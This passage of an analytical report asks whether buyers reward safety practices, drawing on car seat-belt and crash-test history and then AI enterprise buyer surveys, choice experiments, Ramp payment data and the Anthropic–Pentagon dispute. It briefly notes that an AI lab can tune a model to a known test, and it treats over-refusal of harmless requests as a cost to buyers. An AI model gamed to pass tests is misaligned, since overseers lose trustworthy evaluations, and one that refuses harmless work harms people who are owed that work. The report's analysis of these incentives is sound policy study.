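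These numbers make it unlikely that the safety campaign drove customers away, but they don't show that it won many either. Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had barely changed its own, so Ford might have done worse without the campaign, as some of its officials believed. But most buyers declined the belts, and a gain of less than one percentage point in market share would not have worried GM.

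GM responded anyway. Its earlier position was that it would not offer seat belts, but by late fall 1955 it was offering them as an option. This is one of the clearest examples of a company copying a safety feature because a rival advertised it, and it happened when the rival had gained almost no customers.

The copy was poor. Early in 1956 the product-testing group Consumers Union tested 39 brands of seat belt, and two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards, including belts that GM offered on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Buyers could not tell a strong belt from a weak one by looking, so a company could match Ford's advertising without matching the protection. The industry also had no agreed standard. When a standards body proposed to write one, the manufacturers' trade association, which Ronan says GM dominated, objected that another group was already working on it.

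Ronan also repeats the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's account of how the campaign ended. Nader wrote that GM executives pressed their contacts at Ford to drop it, because talk of collisions would put people off buying any car. If Nader is right, the market leader copied the safer company's product and also tried to stop competition over safety.

### Crash-test ratings

Crash-test ratings later gave car buyers the independent check they had lacked in 1956. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American auto insurers, crashes new cars and publishes the results. By 2012 almost every model earned the top rating, "good", in the institute's older frontal test, in which 40 percent of the car's width strikes a barrier. The institute then added a harder "small overlap" test. Only 25 percent of the width strikes the barrier, at 40 miles per hour, so the impact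 often misses the main frame meant to absorb it.

PropertyCasualty360's *IIHS Luxury Safety Test* (2012) reported that only 3 of 11 luxury and near-luxury cars earned one of the top two ratings in the first results. Some makers responded within months. In December 2012, *Honda Shines, Toyota Falls in Latest IIHS Crash Tests* advised shoppers to check the month of manufacture on the door sticker, because Subaru, Volkswagen, Nissan and Ford had changed models partway through production.

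Makers then made deeper design changes. Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, counted thirteen makers that had already redesigned models to do better in the test. Some had reinforced the passenger compartment, and others had added parts that absorb energy or push the car sideways, away from the obstacle. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that makers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by mid-2016, and that nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. At the start of the program, about 10 percent of tested vehicles were rated good and 40 percent poor. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that virtually all were rated good by 2023.

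Better ratings also correspond to fewer deaths on the road. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, IIHS researchers studied frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and differences between drivers. Compared with drivers of poor-rated vehicles, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 percent less likely to die. The reduction was 11 percent for vehicles rated one step below good and 5 percent for those one step above poor, though the 5 percent difference was not statistically significant. Crash records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so these figures include other frontal crashes too, and the benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger.

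IIHS was judging its own program, and well-rated cars may be safer for other reasons. Still, this is better evidence of a real change than the Los Angeles hospital data, because engineers could also inspect the cars and see what the makers had done.

The role of customers is less clear, because none of these figures show buyers abandoning cars with poor ratings. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) describes an industry "eager for a marketable high crash test score", which suggests makers acted on what they expected buyers to do. Expecting to lose sales may be enough to drive the race to the top.

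### People the test leaves out

For its first few years, the small-overlap test covered only the driver's side. In 2016 IIHS ran it on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. The 2015 Toyota RAV4 would have rated poor, with the structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side.

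Carmakers had a reason to protect the driver first, since every car has one, and IIHS had encouraged them to do so if it meant fixing more models quickly. But the institute's comparison with its older frontal test suggests that testing mattered most. When it ran the older test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, both did well. Countries that drive on the left already used a similar test on that side, so carmakers selling worldwide had to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test. It began testing the passenger's side in 2017, and by 2023 virtually every vehicle it tested was good on both sides.

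Carmakers neglected the passenger side when nobody rated it, even though the front-seat passenger is often the buyer's spouse or child. Buyers have even less reason to think about pedestrians, because a softer hood can save a pedestrian's life but doesn't protect the buyer.

In 1997 Euro NCAP, a crash-test program supported by governments and consumer groups, began publishing pedestrian ratings for cars alongside their occupant ratings. Makers were soon advertising four and then five stars for occupants, while most cars stayed at one or two stars out of four for pedestrians. Makers came under more pressure in 2005, when European Union law began requiring new models to pass pedestrian tests, and in 2009, when Euro NCAP merged its separate ratings into one and required a minimum pedestrian score for five stars overall. Pedestrian scores improved, but the two changes came so close together that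 it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

In the United States, neither federal law nor the main crash ratings covered how badly a car's front end injures pedestrians during these years, and the federal regulator did not propose a standard for hoods until 2024. American pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to about 7,500 in 2022. Heavier vehicles, road design and distracted driving may all have contributed, so the increase can't be attributed to the missing rules. But there is little sign that American car buyers demanded protection for pedestrians on their own.

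Europe's experience with car safety ratings suggests that customers may not reward precautions against catastrophic risk even when they can see them. Buyers could look up a car's pedestrian rating for twelve years, but makers mostly competed on the occupant rating. This experience also suggests giving AI models a single well-known grade that covers both reliability and precautions against catastrophe, with a minimum for each. Customers who cared only about reliability would then put pressure on labs to do both.

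### Where the parallel with AI breaks down

Sellers improved most clearly when an outsider ran the same test on everyone, published a result simple enough to advertise, and measured something that helped the buyer. Ford's campaign met only the third condition, and GM could respond by offering weak seat belts. The early European pedestrian ratings met only the first two. Tests of AI vendors' everyday reliability could probably meet all three. This would be harder for catastrophic risk, partly because the benefits extend beyond the buyer, but also for other reasons.

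**The harm is rare or has never happened.** IIHS could check its ratings against thousands of real crashes. Los Angeles County had between 309 and 431 hospital admissions a year for foodborne illness, yet it took 16 years for anyone to show that the most famous finding about them was unreliable. For an AI catastrophe there may be no cases at all. If five equally risky, independent labs each operated for five years without one, that record would still be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a risk of about 11 percent per lab per year. Testers would have to rate a model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards without being able to confirm that better ratings mean fewer disasters.

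**AI models change more often than cars.** A car's structure usually stays the same for several years, so its rating remains useful, though buyers in 2012 still had to check a sticker to know which version they were getting. An AI lab may replace its best model within months and can adjust the filters around it at any time. A lab can therefore fix a weakness much faster than a factory can retool, but it can also tune a model to a known test, much as car makers strengthened the side that IIHS crashed.

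**The frontier AI industry has few sellers.** It looks more like the car industry than the restaurant industry. Los Angeles County had more than 20,000 restaurants, and no single one could do much about the grading system. GM had half the American car market and, if Ronan and Nader are right, helped to block a standard and end a rival's campaign. Ratings can still work in a concentrated industry, as the thirteen makers that redesigned their cars for IIHS show, but the tester's independence matters more. IIHS can test a car without its maker's permission. An outside group can likewise pay for access to an AI model and count its errors, but it needs the lab's cooperation to examine internal security or learn why the lab decided a model was safe to release.

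## What enterprise buyers say they weigh: surveys and choice experiments

Investors, software vendors and consultants now regularly survey companies' AI buyers about how they choose a vendor. Buyers mostly cite performance, price and security. When safety or trust comes up, it usually means protecting the buyer's own data or getting accurate answers. None of the reasons the publishers describe is a practice for reducing catastrophic risk, so the surveys are little help in judging whether buyers would reward a vendor for one.

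### Reasons for switching models

The survey most favorable to safety is also one of the oldest. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers in the fall of 2024. Menlo Ventures' *2024* (2024) reports that their most common reason for moving to a new language model was "security and safety considerations" (46 percent), followed by price (44 percent), performance (42 percent) and expanded capabilities (41 percent).

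This is weak evidence that buyers wanted a more careful lab. The answer combined security with safety, so a buyer worried about hackers and one worried about bioweapons would have chosen the same option. The four reasons were also nearly tied, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on each figure. When Menlo explained why Anthropic's market share had doubled to 24 percent, it pointed to companies that left OpenAI's GPT-4 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the best model available.

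In the summer of 2025 Menlo surveyed a smaller and more technical group, 150 people at large companies and well-funded start-ups that build AI applications. This time performance was the main reason for switching providers, at 61 percent, followed by price at 36 percent and security and compliance at 22 percent, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*. The fall from 46 to 22 percent does not show a trend, because both the respondents and the wording had changed. The 22 percent may also represent about four people, if Menlo put the question only to respondents who had switched vendors in the past year. Menlo Ventures (2025) reports that just 11 percent had done so, or about 17 people.

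*The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* (2026) reports a Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers (CIOs) around the world, conducted for Dataiku, which sells software for running several AI models at once. Fifty-five percent had already switched models at least once, mainly to cut costs, whereas Menlo concluded that companies switch for performance rather than price. Eighty-one percent of the CIOs expected to rely on two or more providers in 2026, and 93 percent said that different models suit different tasks.

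Each finding suits its publisher's business interests. Menlo owns part of a lab that charges premium prices, and Dataiku's software makes it easier to send work to a cheaper model. But both findings could be accurate for the people surveyed. Menlo's respondents build AI products and may value a better model highly. CIOs are responsible for a whole company's technology budget, and CIO Dive reports that 71 percent of the CIOs in the Harris survey expected cuts or a freeze in AI spending if they missed their targets by mid-2026.

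The 55 percent figure may overstate how many companies changed labs. Dataiku describes these CIOs as having switched models in one article and as having switched providers in a later one. Switching puts pressure on a rival only when a company moves between labs. A company that upgrades from one Claude model to the next has switched models without taking business from any lab.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 CIOs and interviewed more than two dozen buyers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Companies preferred leading models from well-known brands for important or highly visible applications, but often looked only at cost for simple internal tasks. Security and cost had gained ground on accuracy and reliability as buying criteria, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign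 that buyers had become more confident in the models. One executive told them that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now", which made price more important.

If the leading models are about equally good, buyers could choose between them based on how cautious each lab is. The executive said price was the deciding factor, although nothing suggests that anyone asked about caution. Price has probably become more important since then. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 23 percent of companies named the price of processing a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure in September 2026, up from 11 percent a month earlier. The question was about infrastructure in general, so it is only indirect evidence of how companies choose a lab.

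Menlo Ventures has continued to attribute Anthropic's growth to capability. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, surveyed 495 American decision-makers and attributed Anthropic's rise to its lead in programming, where they expected users to pay more for better performance. In *2026* (2026), Menlo Ventures reports that Anthropic's share of company spending on model APIs rose from 40 to 55 percent, and comments that "money follows capability". Capability may well explain the increase, but market share alone can't show why companies chose Claude.

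### Who runs the surveys

Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of companies' spending on language models and OpenAI 27 percent. A month later a16z, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share at about 56 percent.

The gap probably has more to do with whom the two firms asked than with their investments, which both disclose. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. They left out start-ups, including the AI coding companies that use Claude heavily. They say their respondents were not a random sample and may be further along with AI than most companies. As a check, they cite payment data from about 1,000 companies, which shows adoption of OpenAI and Anthropic at levels similar to those in the survey.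 Menlo's estimate covers only model use through APIs and gives weight to start-ups' applications. Small differences in how often buyers mention safety don't mean much if the choice of respondents can reverse the ranking of the two largest labs.

Publishers that don't invest in labs could settle some of this, but they have mostly asked other questions. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent surveys, with answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries. It was run by McKinsey, a consulting firm that earns money from helping companies adopt AI. It reports how companies use AI, what it costs them and whether it increases their profits, but not how they choose a supplier. The US Census Bureau has no commercial interest and surveys a representative sample of American businesses, but it asks whether a business used AI in the previous two weeks,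 as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. The payments company Ramp can see which vendors its customers pay, but not why.

The trade publication VentureBeat also left out the reasons, but it measured how hard switching is. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. Forty-seven percent said their company had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year. Of these, 70 percent said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 percent said more than a month. For 45 percent, either performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or they went back to the old model.

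These figures suggest that companies with several vendors can't always move work between them easily. It may be easy for new projects, but a slight preference for a safer lab is unlikely to justify a month of engineering on an application that already works. Safety is therefore more likely to affect a customer's first choice of model than to make the customer switch.

| Survey | Respondents | What they said about choosing a model | Publisher's interest |
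|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, fall 2024 | 600 US IT decision-makers | Security and safety 46%, price 44%, performance 42%, expanded capabilities 41% | Investor in Anthropic |
| Wang and colleagues, spring 2025 | 100 CIOs in 15 industries | Security and cost gaining on accuracy and reliability | Investor in OpenAI |
| Menlo Ventures, summer 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers | Performance 61%, price 36%, security and compliance 22% | Investor in Anthropic |
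| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 executives at very large companies | 65% prefer established suppliers, citing trust, integration and simpler purchasing | Investor in OpenAI |
| Dataiku, February 2026 | 600 CIOs worldwide | Cost is the main reason for switching | Sells software for using several models |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, August 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | No published question on choosing a vendor | Sells AI consulting |
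| Marshall, October 2026 | People who work on AI at companies with 100 or more employees | 47% replaced a model; no question on why | Trade publication |

### What "safety" and "trust" refer to

The a16z survey of January 2026 reports rising trust in frontier labs. Its main evidence is that about 80 percent of companies were comfortable using models hosted by the labs themselves, up from about 40 percent in March 2024. The alternative is to get the same models through a cloud provider, so this comfort is largely about who handles the company's data. The survey also lists trust as a reason for buying from established software companies such as Microsoft, and as a benefit of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Buyers trusted these models more because they found the answers more accurate and easier to explain. A lab could earn all of these kinds of trust without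 testing whether its models could help someone build a weapon.

VentureBeat uses "trust" in yet another sense, to mean confidence in a type of product rather than in a particular lab. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on companies that use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In August 2026, 56 percent of respondents at these companies said they let agents make some changes to working software without human review, or planned to within a year, down from 75 percent in July. The drop may partly reflect who happened to answer.

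McKinsey came closest to asking about harm to the public. It asked respondents which AI-related risks, from a list, their organizations were working to reduce. Most of the options, such as inaccurate answers, hacking, legal violations and reputational damage, would mainly hurt the company itself, but the list also included risks to national security, political stability and physical safety. However, the question covered risks companies manage in their own use of AI, and a company may worry about national security without considering it when choosing a lab.

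None of the reported reasons for choosing a model involves tests for dangerous capabilities, outside inspections or a willingness to delay a release. Their absence isn't evidence that buyers don't care about them, because survey respondents usually choose from a list of options, and a survey that doesn't list "tests its models for bioweapon risk" can't measure how many buyers would have picked it. The publishers mostly give results without the exact questions, so even when respondents chose safety, it is hard to know what they meant by it.

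Adding safety as an option would help, but the answers would probably overstate how much buyers care about it. Executives can tell a survey company that safety matters without committing to anything, and few would want to say that it doesn't. Many might select the option and still buy the cheaper model.

The published results also don't show how many buyers would avoid a model that refuses too many requests. This is a serious gap, because the argument that customers push rivals to copy safety practices depends on what buyers will tolerate as well as what they like. Anthropic's customers complained loudly about data retention in 2026, but none of the surveys would have predicted how they would weigh their privacy against a safeguard meant to protect the public.

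### Requirements that can block a purchase

Rankings of buyers' reasons for switching may understate how much they care about security. If a company considers only labs that pass its security review, it has no reason to mention security when it explains why it chose one of them over the others.

Studies of failed projects support this reading. For *Harnessing Enterprise Value*, Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami (2026) asked 150 senior decision-makers, in a survey for the venture capital firm Madrona, why trial projects did not lead to full use. Difficulty connecting the product to existing systems ranked first, followed by requirements for security, privacy and legal compliance. "Didn't work as promised" ranked only sixth, according to Madrona. In the Harris survey, 85 percent of CIOs said that AI projects had been delayed or stopped because people could not trace or explain what the system did.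 Menlo's 2024 respondents blamed data privacy for 21 percent of failed trials and hallucinations for 15 percent.

Buyers can put more pressure on labs with a requirement than with a preference. If every hospital insists on a certain data-protection term, a lab that wants to sell to hospitals must offer it, however good its model is. This would partly solve what Adler calls the adoption problem, because it reaches the slowest lab as well as the average one. But a lab can ignore the requirement by giving up those customers, and a requirement only works for practices that buyers check.

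### What analysts tell buyers to check

Published checklists suggest that buyers mostly check the product. Forrester, which advises companies on technology, compared ten model providers on 21 criteria in 2024. The criteria it describes include performance on standard tests, speed, pricing, security and tools for building applications. Forrester also assessed the companies, mainly their vision, their plans and whether they would stay in business. One criterion, "model alignment", more likely refers to adapting a model to the customer's needs than to AI safety, because Forrester lists it with the tools that customers use to build and manage applications.

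TechTarget's *How to evaluate LLMs for enterprise use cases* addresses a lab's conduct more directly. Its checklist for buyers includes "vendor transparency", which covers how clearly a vendor explains its training data, safety mechanisms and promises to cover customers' legal costs. The article criticizes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for releasing its Grok 4 model with test results in mathematics and programming but no discussion of safety audits or safeguards against misuse.

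The article, though, advises buyers to make up for such gaps by testing models on their own contracts, emails and policy documents. That would show whether Grok 4 makes mistakes with a company's contracts, but not whether xAI had checked for dangerous capabilities, and it gives xAI no reason to start. The checklist mentions refusals only as something to look for when testing a model for bias.

Dataiku's guide for businesses shows how a safety reputation can influence a recommendation without much checking. The guide compares models on six criteria: performance, cost, how much text a model can handle, where a company can run it, data privacy and ease of management. It recommends Claude Opus 4.8 to regulated industries such as health care and finance because of its "safety-first design" and its data policies. The policy it cites is that Anthropic does not train on API customers' data by default,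 but it says the same about two OpenAI models, so that policy doesn't set Claude apart from them. The rest of the recommendation seems to depend on Claude's reputation.

A buyer who wanted to reward practices that reduce catastrophic risk would have to ask about the lab as well as the model. The buyer could ask whether outsiders tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release, who at the lab can stop a release and whether anyone ever has, and whether the lab publishes results that make it look bad. A large bank or a government department could make satisfactory answers a condition of its contract. If the practice cost as little as the $5 million test in the earlier example, a few such buyers would be enough to give a lab reason to adopt it.

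Even a careful questionnaire might not be enough for buyers to judge a vendor's safety precautions. CIO Dive reports that nearly three in four CIOs in the Harris survey regretted a major decision they had made about an AI vendor or platform in the previous 18 months. If buyers often misjudge products they can try out, they will have more trouble judging precautions they never see.

### Choice experiments

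Economists use discrete-choice experiments to find out what people will give up for a feature, which these experiments measure better than surveys do. In this form of what marketers call conjoint analysis, people choose repeatedly between products whose features and prices vary. Someone who says that privacy matters but always picks the cheaper, less private product shows that it doesn't matter very much to them. The choices are still hypothetical, but *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) argues that the method is more reliable than other ways of asking people about their preferences. The paper used it to study which ethical principles people in different cultures want AI systems to follow.

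Researchers usually assume that each product has a value to the buyer, V, plus a random part that they can't observe. In a common version of the model:

V = (weight of feature 1 × feature 1) + (weight of feature 2 × feature 2) + … − (weight of price × price)

Chance of choosing A over B = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Researchers then find the weights that best fit the choices people made. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of price gives the amount people would pay for that feature.

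The experiment closest to the customer argument studied consumers rather than enterprise buyers. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical AI subscriptions and could turn down both. The subscriptions differed in monthly price, whether people at the company reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. The researchers also varied how sensitive the task was, drawing on tasks each respondent had described, because someone may accept less privacy for a recipe than for a medical question.

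This design could put a price on privacy, a kind of safety that protects the buyer. It can't put one on catastrophic-risk practices, because none of the features protects anyone except the user. The study also found that almost 99 percent of the consumers surveyed had heard of ChatGPT, but slightly under 80 percent had heard of Claude, so at least a fifth of them couldn't choose Claude for its safety reputation.

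Another consumer study, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), asked people directly how much they would pay for AI agents that handle everyday and work tasks. Each one-unit increase on the study's measure of trust in AI was associated with higher odds of paying something, by a factor of 1.45 for a one-time purchase and 1.52 for a monthly fee. For someone with a 50 percent chance of paying a monthly fee, that increase would correspond to a chance of about 60 percent. But among those willing to pay, people with more trust did not offer significantly more.

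If companies behave the same way, a reputation for safety would help a lab win customers but not charge them more. That would be enough for the customer argument, since rivals would still lose sales. But the study measured trust in AI as a whole. An increase in such trust would help every lab, including careless ones, much as good sellers in Akerlof's model raise the reputation of all sellers. The study also shows only that trust and willingness to pay are correlated, and people may trust AI more because they already find it useful.

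*From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) lists studies that apply these methods to smart-home privacy, care robots, workplace monitoring, the design of AI interfaces and people's moral concern for AI systems. Neither that list nor the consumer studies include an experiment in which professional buyers choose between AI labs. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether these buyers will pay for safety, and it seems fairly cheap compared with what companies spend on models.

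### What an experiment on AI labs could measure

Suppose researchers asked a few hundred corporate buyers to choose between pairs of models that differed in price, error rate, how often they refused harmless requests, and whether an independent group had tested them for dangerous capabilities. The numbers below are invented to illustrate what the researchers could learn.

If the independent test had a weight of 0.3 and each extra dollar per million tokens had a weight of 0.1, buyers would pay $3 more per million tokens for a tested model. If two models cost the same and differed only in testing, about 57 percent of buyers would choose the tested one. That modest advantage could be worth a lot to a lab with billions of dollars in revenue.

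The experiment could also measure how many refusals would cancel out this advantage. If each additional percentage point of refused harmless requests had a weight of 0.05, a safeguard that refused 6 more of every 100 harmless requests would cancel the benefit of the test. Ordinary surveys can't detect this, because a buyer can truthfully say that safety matters and still reject the safer model for being annoying to use.

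Researchers could then replace the independent test with a safety policy the lab wrote itself. If buyers gave the policy a weight of 0.25, it would win about 83 percent as many extra customers as the independent test. That is well above the 55 percent at which the publicity label in the earlier example became more profitable than the real practice. These buyers would sincerely prefer safer labs, but their spending would still mostly reward good publicity. If they gave the lab's own policy a weight close to zero, labs would have a strong reason to pay for independent tests.

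## What businesses paid for in 2026, and the effect of the Pentagon dispute

Surveys record only what buyers say about AI vendors. The most detailed public record of which vendors they pay comes from Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill-payment software. Its figures for 2026 show Anthropic overtaking OpenAI. During that rise, the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic because the company would not drop two limits on military use of Claude. The dispute gave buyers an unusually public reason to prefer one lab to the other, so it offers a rare chance to see whether such reasons affect what they buy.

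### What the Ramp AI Index counts

Ramp's monthly AI Index counts a business as a lab's customer if it paid the lab anything that month by card, invoice or bank transfer (Ramp, 2026). The index covered about 30,000 businesses when it began in 2025 and now covers more than 85,000.

The index counts any payment, so a firm with one subscription weighs as much as a firm that spends millions. Actual spending is far more concentrated. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the top 1 percent of firms spent a median of about $10,200. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, adds that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. A lab could therefore lose a few of its largest customers, and much of its income, without visibly changing the index.

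The sample also leans toward companies that like new technology. Ramp (2025) concedes that businesses that choose Ramp may be more likely to buy AI. In September 2026, about 80 percent of the software and information companies in the sample paid for AI, compared with 33 percent of hotels and restaurants.

Ramp's index misses some AI use. It doesn't include free tools, employees' personal accounts, or Claude bought through Amazon's cloud, since that payment goes to Amazon. An OpenAI spokesperson raised a related objection in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, saying that customers don't pay for the company's large business projects with a credit card. The objection is only partly fair, because Ramp also counts invoices. But the index entirely leaves out large companies that pay their bills through other software, and it isn't obvious which lab benefits from that.

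### Anthropic's rise

Anthropic was growing quickly well before its dispute with the Pentagon. Its share of businesses doubled from 7 percent in March 2025 to 14.3 percent that October, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*.

| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
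| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | about 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026, as first published | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| April 2026, implied by the new method | about 38.5% | about 39.6% |
| May 2026 | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| September 2026 | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The two April rows differ because Ramp changed its method when it published the May figures (*How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*). A month earlier, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* had announced that Anthropic had taken the lead. But the monthly changes Ramp later gave imply that, under the new method, OpenAI was still about a point ahead in April and Anthropic passed it in May. The new method also accounts for about 4 of the 9 points Anthropic appears to have gained between April and July.

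Growth then slowed sharply. Anthropic gained 6.3 points in March alone, but only 1.3 points between July and October.

For much of this period, businesses were adding Anthropic rather than leaving OpenAI. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that about 79 percent of Anthropic's customers in January also paid OpenAI, and that each lab lost about 4 percent of its business customers a month. OpenAI's losses would have been higher if many companies had been switching. A company has less reason to copy a competitor's safety practices if its customers try that competitor without leaving. Still, some of the money spent on Anthropic might otherwise have gone to OpenAI, and by February Anthropic was winning about 70 percent of first-time buyers who chose between the two.

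### Having a vendor and relying on it

Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a VentureBeat survey meant to measure how much companies depend on each vendor. In August 2026, VentureBeat asked people at 169 organizations with at least 100 employees about their orchestration platforms, the software that controls which AI agents run when and what each one may access.

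Of the 75 organizations that had OpenAI's platform, 52 (69 percent) called it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that had Anthropic's (38 percent). Even in a random sample, figures based on so few organizations could be off by 10 to 14 percentage points, but chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

However, the respondents volunteered, and many worked at mid-sized companies outside the technology industry, where Anthropic is weaker. The most popular platform changed with each round of the survey, from Microsoft's to Anthropic's, back to Microsoft's and then to OpenAI's, as the mix of respondents changed. A company can also run Claude on another firm's platform, so the survey may understate how much these organizations depend on Anthropic's models.

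Even so, it shows why a payment is weak evidence of commitment. A company that tries Claude in one department while running its main systems on OpenAI's platform raises Anthropic's share in Ramp's index as much as a company that has moved everything to Claude. Anthropic came closer to OpenAI on future interest. Thirty-six organizations were considering adopting its platform, adding it, or switching to it, compared with 41 for OpenAI, which already had many more users.

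Ramp's token spending figures come closer to measuring reliance, though they cover a smaller group of businesses that use a Ramp product to track this spending. Anthropic received 60.5 percent of the group's token spending in the week ending October 23, up from 51.3 percent four weeks earlier, while OpenAI's share fell from 44.2 to 35.1 percent.

OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42 percent in those weeks, and Anthropic's by 16 percent. Ramp's totals imply that these businesses bought roughly a quarter more tokens from OpenAI than before and still paid it less. A large shift in spending like this one can therefore come from a price cut, without customers leaving OpenAI or thinking less of it.

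### Why businesses chose Anthropic

The simplest explanation is that programmers like Claude. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. In March, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, Anthropic already led OpenAI in software and information, finance, and professional services, the three sectors that buy the most AI, while OpenAI led in every other sector.

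Kharazian also emphasizes early adopters. Anthropic was popular from the start with engineers and whoever in an office knew the most about AI, and he finds that the wider market tends to follow them a few months later. In March, 66 percent of companies with venture capital funding paid Anthropic and 59 percent paid OpenAI. He thinks investors help spread AI tools by negotiating deals for all the companies they fund and by expecting founders to use the latest products. If so, many of Anthropic's later customers may be following a fairly small group's choice, and their own views on safety would have little effect on what they buy.

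But Kharazian doubts that product quality and early adopters explain everything. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, he considers Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, roughly equal to OpenAI's Codex, and says Codex is cheaper and arguably better on some benchmarks. Businesses often choose the cheaper of two similar products, yet Anthropic had so many customers that it was limiting how much they could use. He suggests that the company has become "cool", and that choosing a lab may come to express a buyer's identity, like the color of message bubbles on an iPhone.

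Kharazian links this partly to the Pentagon dispute and thinks "a certain class of user noticed" the contrast between the companies. The singer Katy Perry and US senator Brian Schatz mentioned using Claude after the backlash against OpenAI's military agreement.

This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on the two products being equal in performance and price. Programmers may notice differences that benchmarks miss, or may not want to learn a new tool. The usage limits are ambiguous evidence too, because a lab can run out of computing power through strong demand or through buying too little of it. Even if customers are choosing for some reason other than performance and price, that reason need not be safety. Habit, fashion and admiration for the company's politics would look the same in payment data.

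Safety may well be part of Anthropic's brand, but buyers can think of Anthropic as the principled lab even if they can't name any of its precautions.

Two months later, Kharazian was more pessimistic about Anthropic. He warned that the company earns more when customers use more tokens, which gives it a reason to steer them toward expensive models. Customers were complaining about outages, usage limits and worse results, and a model update had tripled the token cost of any prompt that included an image. He now described the cost of switching between Claude and Codex as minimal.

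All these warnings were about price and reliability, which suggests he thought those would make businesses leave. Anthropic nevertheless gained another 2.5 points in May. Perhaps customers minded the outages less than he expected, but the index is also poor at detecting unhappy customers, since it still counts a company that halves its use of Claude. Prices were clearly under pressure by late summer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that the average token price had fallen 41 percent since March and that some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff.

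xAI, which Ramp now lists as SpaceXAI, has also grown, though it is not a safety-branded vendor. TechTarget criticized the company for releasing Grok 4 without discussing safety audits. Its share of businesses rose from under 2 percent in February to 6.3 percent in October, including 2.2 points in October alone, twice Anthropic's gain that month. Kharazian thinks it is following Anthropic's path, with a strong programming tool followed by a popular agent for general use. Its share is still small, and some safety-minded buyers may be avoiding it. But if a lab with a weak safety reputation can grow in the same way, Anthropic's growth is weaker evidence that businesses were paying for safety.

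### The Pentagon dispute

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts of the dispute. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

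Anthropic's chief executive explained both limits in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said today's models are too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human, and would endanger soldiers and civilians, but he did not rule out such weapons forever.

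These limits don't fit neatly into either kind of safety. The weapons limit partly protects the buyer, whose own troops could die if the model made a mistake. The surveillance limit protects the public from the buyer, so the buyer has a direct reason to oppose it. Neither is a catastrophic-risk practice like testing a model for dangerous capabilities. The limits also existed only in the contract, which made them weaker in practice than the argument over them suggests. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

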